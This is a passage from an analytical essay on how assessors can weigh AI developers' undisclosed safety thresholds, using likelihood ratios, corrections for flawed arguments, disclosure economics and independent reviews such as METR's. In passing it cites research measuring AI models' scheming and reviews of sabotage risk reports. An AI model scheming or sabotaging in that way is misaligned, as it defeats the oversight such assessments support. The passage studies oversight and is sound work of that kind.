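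Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different decision than a 0.2% chance. The shuttle example supports both sides. The NASA managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was worse than no number for anyone who believed it, but Feynman could show it was absurd because they had stated it.

MIRI's critics could also apply the essay's standard to the essay itself. It claims that frontier AI research is very likely to end in an extinction-level disaster, but gives neither a probability nor a derivation. It also says that a reader needn't share this belief to see the gaps in the frameworks. That seems right, because the lack of miss rates would matter even to someone who thought the danger was small.

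The developers' argument is a better excuse for some gaps than for others. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish between problems on which scientists have not reached a consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people know what to do but haven't done it. The baseline rate of bioterrorism attempts is an example of scientific uncertainty, but Anthropic could have explained what "±" meant without any scientific advance.

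Feakins and colleagues at York take a safety engineering approach. They expect many quantitative methods to struggle with AI, and they accept qualitative arguments if these come from an established process that begins before training. The developer lists the possible hazards, removes those it can, reduces the others and records what remains. A named person, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

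They cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research as an implicit argument of this kind. The two organisations reported that a training method could reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Under the York approach, the developer would record the last 1% as a residual risk, and someone would have to take responsibility for it. An unexplained threshold would be less worrying in such a document, because readers could see which hazard it addressed, who had accepted it and what other protection there was if it was wrong.

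Feakins and colleagues have so far worked through one illustrative argument covering two hazards. MIRI could also object that a list of hazards contains only those somebody has thought of. The York group would probably answer that this is why the list has to stay open throughout the system's life. An open list helps with dangers that appear gradually, but not with one that is catastrophic the first time it appears.

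### Conditions both sides could accept

Defenders and critics of unexplained calculations disagree about how much trust AI developers have earned, but their arguments lead to similar conditions for relying on a calculation that the public can't see.

- **Someone independent has the evidence and can rerun the calculation.** Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with a person who holds the evidence. MIRI's authors would prefer public numbers but would accept closed sessions, provided that the auditors and regulators have the skill to find faults and the power to stop the work.
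- **The developer uses the calculation only for a purpose on which someone has tested it.** Defenders of unexplained medical tools rely on trials for a particular use, so they have no reason to trust the same tool for another one.
- **The developer states how uncertain the result is.** This can be a range, or a plain account in words of what the developer doesn't know. Neither Durán and Formanek nor the York group expects certainty.
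- **Secrecy covers only what would cause harm if it became public.** The security argument protects a list of laboratory steps. It does not protect the sample size or the name of the person who approved the threshold.
- **Outsiders can report a suspected mistake and get an answer.** The Houston district could not offer this, because nobody there could check a score.
- **A number that nobody can test doesn't settle the decision alone.** Wisconsin's judges set this condition for a prison sentence. For an AI model, it means that a developer can use an estimate of one catastrophe in a million years to compare two safeguards, but needs other grounds for releasing the model.

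## Turning the findings into a weight

An assessor will usually find that a threshold meets some of these conditions and fails others. The developer may have fixed it in advance but kept the derivation private, or let a reviewer read the derivation but not rerun it. The assessor still has to decide how much more confident the result should make them, and whether they are then confident enough to act.

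### How far a pass should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, which is the fraction inside Good's confirmation measure, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Odds of 4 to 1 mean the claim is four times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 80%.

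Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a model is safe, and the developer then reports that the model passed its test. A safe model would get a reported pass 95% of the time. How much the pass should change the assessor's odds depends on how often an unsafe model would also get one.

| | Open threshold, fixed in advance | Private threshold, chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reported pass if the model is safe | 95% | 95% |
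| Chance of a reported pass if it is unsafe | 5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | 1.9 |
| Odds that the model is safe after the pass | 76 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Probability that it is safe | About 99% | About 88% |

The gap looks bigger when measured by the chance that the model is unsafe. That chance starts at 20% and falls to 1.3% after the open pass, but only to 11.6% after the private one, which is about nine times as high.

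The 50% figure is compatible with an honest developer. The test itself may miss only 5% of unsafe models under either threshold. The figure reaches 50% if the developer's choices would turn a little under half of the other 95% from failures into passes. The developer might pick the threshold after seeing the scores or count ambiguous attempts in the model's favour, but it might also honestly set the threshold too high.

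Nobody can measure that 50% directly, so an assessor can use a range instead. If an unsafe model would get a reported pass somewhere between 20% and 80% of the time, the probability that the model is safe is between 95% and 83%. Evidence from the earlier checks can narrow the range. For example, an older document that already contains the threshold shows that the developer didn't pick it afterwards. The assessor should write the range down before looking at the result, for the same reason that a developer should register its threshold.

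People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on the likelihood ratio. Someone who began at even odds would be 95% sure after the open pass and 66% sure after the private one.

When a developer reports several private passes, multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence, because a developer that interferes with one result may interfere with them all. Suppose half of developers never interfere with a result and the other half always find a way to report a pass. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, and so do three passes together, whereas multiplying would give 6.9. Almost every unsafe model with three passes would come from a developer that was always going to report them, so the second and third passes add almost nothing.

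### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some developers may claim a very small probability of disaster instead of a pass. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual probability, a reader has to allow for a flaw:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

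where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the total risk is about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its estimate to one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would lower it to about 6 in a million.

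The exact value of a claimed probability therefore deserves the least attention when that probability is very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure of 10⁻²⁰ would have been just as informative, because any realistic chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than either number.

A 1% chance of a flaw may be too low for a developer's private derivation. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions understate the share of flawed papers, because many stay in print. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, and audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets.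 Most such errors probably don't change a conclusion. But those papers had been peer reviewed, whereas only a few people, all from one company, may have read a private derivation.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully by dividing an argument into its theory, model and calculations. For a biological threshold, the theory might be that novices fail because they can't troubleshoot laboratory work. The model would be the chain from attackers to deaths, and the calculations would be the spreadsheet. An assessor who is 99% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the model and 98% sure of the calculations should be about 87% sure of the whole argument. With a 13% chance of a flaw, the risk in the example rises to about 128 in a million. Checking every cell of the spreadsheet would lower the risk only to about 110 in a million, so a reviewer with limited time should spend most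 of it on the model.

The hardest input to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. The assessor could use the risk they would have estimated without the argument. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, capable AI with no new safeguards adds 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk. Using that figure in place of one in a thousand gives a total risk of about 91 in a million.

Allowing for a possible flaw raises the risk estimate when the claimed risk is one in a million, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw might just as easily mean the true risk is lower. The correction matters much less for a developer that admits to a risk of 10%.

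A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the doubt, which answers critics who could also call the exercise hopeless because no argument is ever certain. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk drops to about 1.1 in a million. This works only if the arguments can't share a mistake. Two arguments that start from the same virology test would share any fault in it.

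### What a reader can infer from silence

Economists have an argument for assuming the worst about withheld information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer should assume that the missing information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently that year. Milgrom notes that the argument also fits a firm trying to persuade its regulator.

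Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the logic with students' grade averages, spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose their grades, the rest average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would then be assumed to have lower grades than they do, so they disclose too. The remaining students average 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 the same reason to disclose. This continues until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain by disclosing.

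In practice people keep plenty of things to themselves, and later models explain why. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. If disclosing costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, the cut-off T is where the two choices are equally good:

T − 0.3 = (2.0 + T) ÷ 2, so T = 2.6.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt future earnings. One answer, as Smith presents it, is that some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. The table applies the different models to the same students, whose overall average is 3.0.

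| Situation | Who stays silent | Expected average of a silent student |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and everyone has grades | Nobody above 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Disclosure costs 0.3 grade points | Everyone below 2.6 | 2.3 |
| One student in five has no grades yet and can't prove it | Those students, and everyone else below 2.62 | 2.62 |

Silence is still bad news in the last two rows, but much milder.

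Verrecchia's model applies to the derivation of a biological threshold, because publishing it could do real harm. A developer could disclose the meaning of a "±" sign, the number of participants or the date on which it chose the threshold with almost no harm, so the model doesn't apply to those details. An assessor should therefore treat a missing date as a worse sign than a missing list of laboratory steps.

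Dye's explanation is a weaker defense for developers than for students. A student without grades is, on average, an ordinary student, but if a developer can't disclose a derivation because it never had one, its threshold is arbitrary, which is what the assessor was worried about. The explanation is a better defense when the missing information is something a developer may reasonably not know, such as how often its test misses a dangerous model.

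These models also depend on readers treating nondisclosure as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

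People who read safety cases rarely find out whether a missing derivation was sound, so they are in the same position as the players who got no feedback and were too trusting. The models also leave out a more ordinary explanation for many gaps, which is that the writer may not have thought anyone would want to know. An assessor can test this by asking, since a developer that left something out for that reason should be willing to answer.

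### Redactions for security

A redaction made for security reasons is harder to interpret because the stated reason may be both true and convenient. The closest evidence comes from American companies, which can black out parts of important contracts in their public filings to protect trade secrets.

To measure hidden bad news, the accounting professors Bao, Kim and Su took the number of shares that investors had sold short, betting on a fall in the price, and removed the part that other factors could explain (*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). When this measure was high, companies asked to redact more in the next quarter, even after the researchers allowed for competition. Redactions from those periods tended to precede poor results. Those made when the measure was low tended to precede good results, which suggests that the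 companies making them were protecting real secrets.

The link between redaction and bad news was stronger where companies faced less risk of lawsuits and less monitoring by large investors. Oversight of redactions may also matter. From 2019, companies no longer needed the regulator's advance approval to redact. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that companies redacted more often after the change, and that insider trading after redacted filings became more pronounced. Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders who sold shares after a redacted filing made larger profits, particularly when the company had private bad news or trade secrets.

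The studies cover contracts, not safety cases, and their findings are correlations. Still, they suggest that the same legal ground covers both honest and self-serving redactions, and that self-serving redactions are more common where nobody is checking. California's SB 53 also lets AI developers make their own redactions.

An assessor can use a likelihood ratio to decide how much an omission should count against a claim. Suppose 95% of developers with a sound biological derivation would redact it, and so would 98% of those with a weak one. The ratio is 0.97, so the redaction barely changes the odds that the derivation is sound. Suppose instead that only 5% of developers with a sound trial would leave out the number of participants, but 20% of those with a weak trial would. The ratio is 0.25, so an assessor who had put the odds that the trial was sound at 4 to 1 should lower them to even.

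An independent reader of the full text can settle much of this. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted version and assessed the cuts on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR can treat those cuts as neutral. They can't do the same for METR's later study at Anthropic, because the company removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

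### What a reviewer's word adds

A favourable review also has a likelihood ratio, which is 1 if the reviewer approves everything. In the example, the private pass left the odds at 7.6 to 1. If a reviewer would endorse 90% of the safe models that reach this stage and 30% of the unsafe ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds by 3, to about 23 to 1, or a 96% probability that the model is safe. If the reviewer sees only documents the developer selected, and would endorse 60% of the unsafe models, the endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which gives 92%.

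METR's access to internal material and its persistence in seeking evidence both lower the 30%. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic sabotage report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which a company trying to hide problems would have been reluctant to share. METR also asked for more evidence after reading the drafts, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. For a 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR read five passages Anthropic cut from the public version and received responses to more than two dozen questions.

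An endorsement applies only to the version the reviewer saw. METR said it would publish a further review if changes in Anthropic's updated public text materially affected METR's opinions. Without such a promise, an assessor has to compare the versions or ask the reviewer whether the endorsement still stands.

### Why a reported failure counts for more

The same illustrative figures also apply when a developer reports a failure. A safe model fails 5% of the time. An unsafe model fails 95% of the time under the open threshold, while under the private one the developer reports a failure 50% of the time. A reported failure under the private threshold is therefore ten times as likely if the model is unsafe. This changes the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to 4 to 10, which is a 29% probability that the model is safe.

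So a private pass multiplies the odds by only 1.9, while a private failure divides them by 10. The difference comes from the developer's discretion, because a company that wants to release a model has reasons to turn a failure into a pass but very few to do the reverse.

Some failures deserve less weight than that, particularly on rule-out tests, which harmless models can also fail. If 95% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones would fail an open test, a failure raises the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only about 2.4. Claude Sonnet 4's failure on the virology test was of this kind.

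A developer may also gain from a reputation for building powerful models, so announcing that a model is dangerous may partly be advertising. An assessor can consider what the developer gave up in making the announcement. OpenAI, for example, paused internal work on Astra, a sacrifice that makes publicity a less likely motive.

### A scale from no weight to full weight

For an assessor with many numbers to judge, a scale with fixed steps is quicker than estimating several probabilities for each number, and easier for colleagues to challenge. The percentages below are illustrative. They assume that a safe model gets a reported pass 95% of the time and that the odds that a model is safe start at 4 to 1.

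| Weight | What the assessor has confirmed | Unsafe models that would still get a pass | Chance that the model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The threshold or scoring rule is missing, or no model could fail | 95% | 20% |
| Slight | The score, threshold and scoring rule are available, and a dangerous model could fail | 50% | 12% |
| Some | The developer fixed the threshold before the test, and the result clears it by more than the margin of error | 35% | 8% |
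| Moderate | An independent reviewer has rerun the derivation and changed its main assumptions | 20% | 5% |
| Strong | Independent testers have also repeated the test | 10% | 3% |
| Full | The derivation is public and has survived outside attempts to find a fault | 5% | 1.3% |

Each step normally requires the ones above it in the table. Rerunning a derivation adds little if the developer chose the scoring rule after the test. Full weight means only that the number deserves as much confidence as the test can support, so a poor test gives weak evidence even when its threshold is fully disclosed.

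There are other ways to justify more weight. For a safety filter, outside testers could send 3,000 varied requests and measure the miss rate, which would justify strong weight without anybody seeing the formula. If outsiders rebuild the risk model from public data and arrive at a similar threshold, their result could replace the reviewer's rerun, provided they didn't simply borrow the developer's assumptions. An annual probability of catastrophe should never get more than moderate weight, because nobody can test it against results. The correction for a flawed argument also applies to it.

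A number should move down a step if the developer loosened the threshold without reporting the result under the old one, or if it won't disclose a fact that would be harmless to publish. It should also move down if a reviewer says the developer removed evidence important to the conclusion.

xAI's statement that Grok 4.6 scored below its safety thresholds gets no weight on this scale, since xAI has published no value for them. Claude Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× deserves some weight if "±" meant a standard deviation, but only slight weight if it meant a 95% margin. The unexplained change of grading rubric is a reason to choose the lower step.

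### From a weight to a decision

How sure an assessor needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model would do 50 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds of safety are better than 50 to 1. The open pass meets that standard at 76 to 1, but the private pass falls short even with the good reviewer's endorsement. For a small trial with a few trusted customers, the harm might be only five times as large, and the private pass would be enough. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, the required odds may be in the thousands or far higher, and no single test result will reach them.

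An assessor who doubts a threshold can add a safety margin by requiring a better score than the developer does. In the simple risk model described earlier, the added risk is proportional to the uplift minus 1. Halving the risk allowed by a 2.8× threshold therefore lowers the limit to 1.9×, and cutting the risk tenfold lowers it to 1.18×. Sonnet 4's average would pass at 1.9×, but the top of its interval would not on either reading of "±". Groups of about nine people are too small to show that a model is below 1.18×. A margin can compensate for a threshold that is somewhat too high, but not for a test that measures the wrong skill.

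**Approve with conditions.** A regulator or customer can allow limited use while the developer supplies what is missing. The conditions should be easy to check, for example:

- a named reviewer reruns the derivation within 60 days
- access stays limited to approved users until then
- the approval lapses automatically if the deadline passes, the developer changes the model or safeguards, or monitoring finds more incidents than the developer predicted.

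The automatic lapse matters because a regulator that has to reopen a decision will face pressure to leave it alone. Conditional approval works for harms that appear gradually and that the developer can stop. It doesn't work for releasing a model's weights, because the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

**The conclusion shouldn't depend on one undisclosed number.** Under the strictest version of this rule, an assessor sets the likelihood ratio of every undisclosed pass to 1 and checks whether the decision still stands. A milder version caps their combined effect, much as the output floor limits how far a bank's private model can lower its capital requirement. An assessor might let all the undisclosed passes together multiply the odds by at most 2. With a cap, the assessor also doesn't have to work out how far the passes depend on each other, which has been a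 problem for confidence formulas for whole safety cases. The cap shouldn't apply to reported failures, which need an explanation before anyone approves the model.

In the example, the private pass alone is just inside that cap. Raising the odds from 7.6:1 to the required 50:1 would take other evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 6.6, or 12.5 under the strict version.
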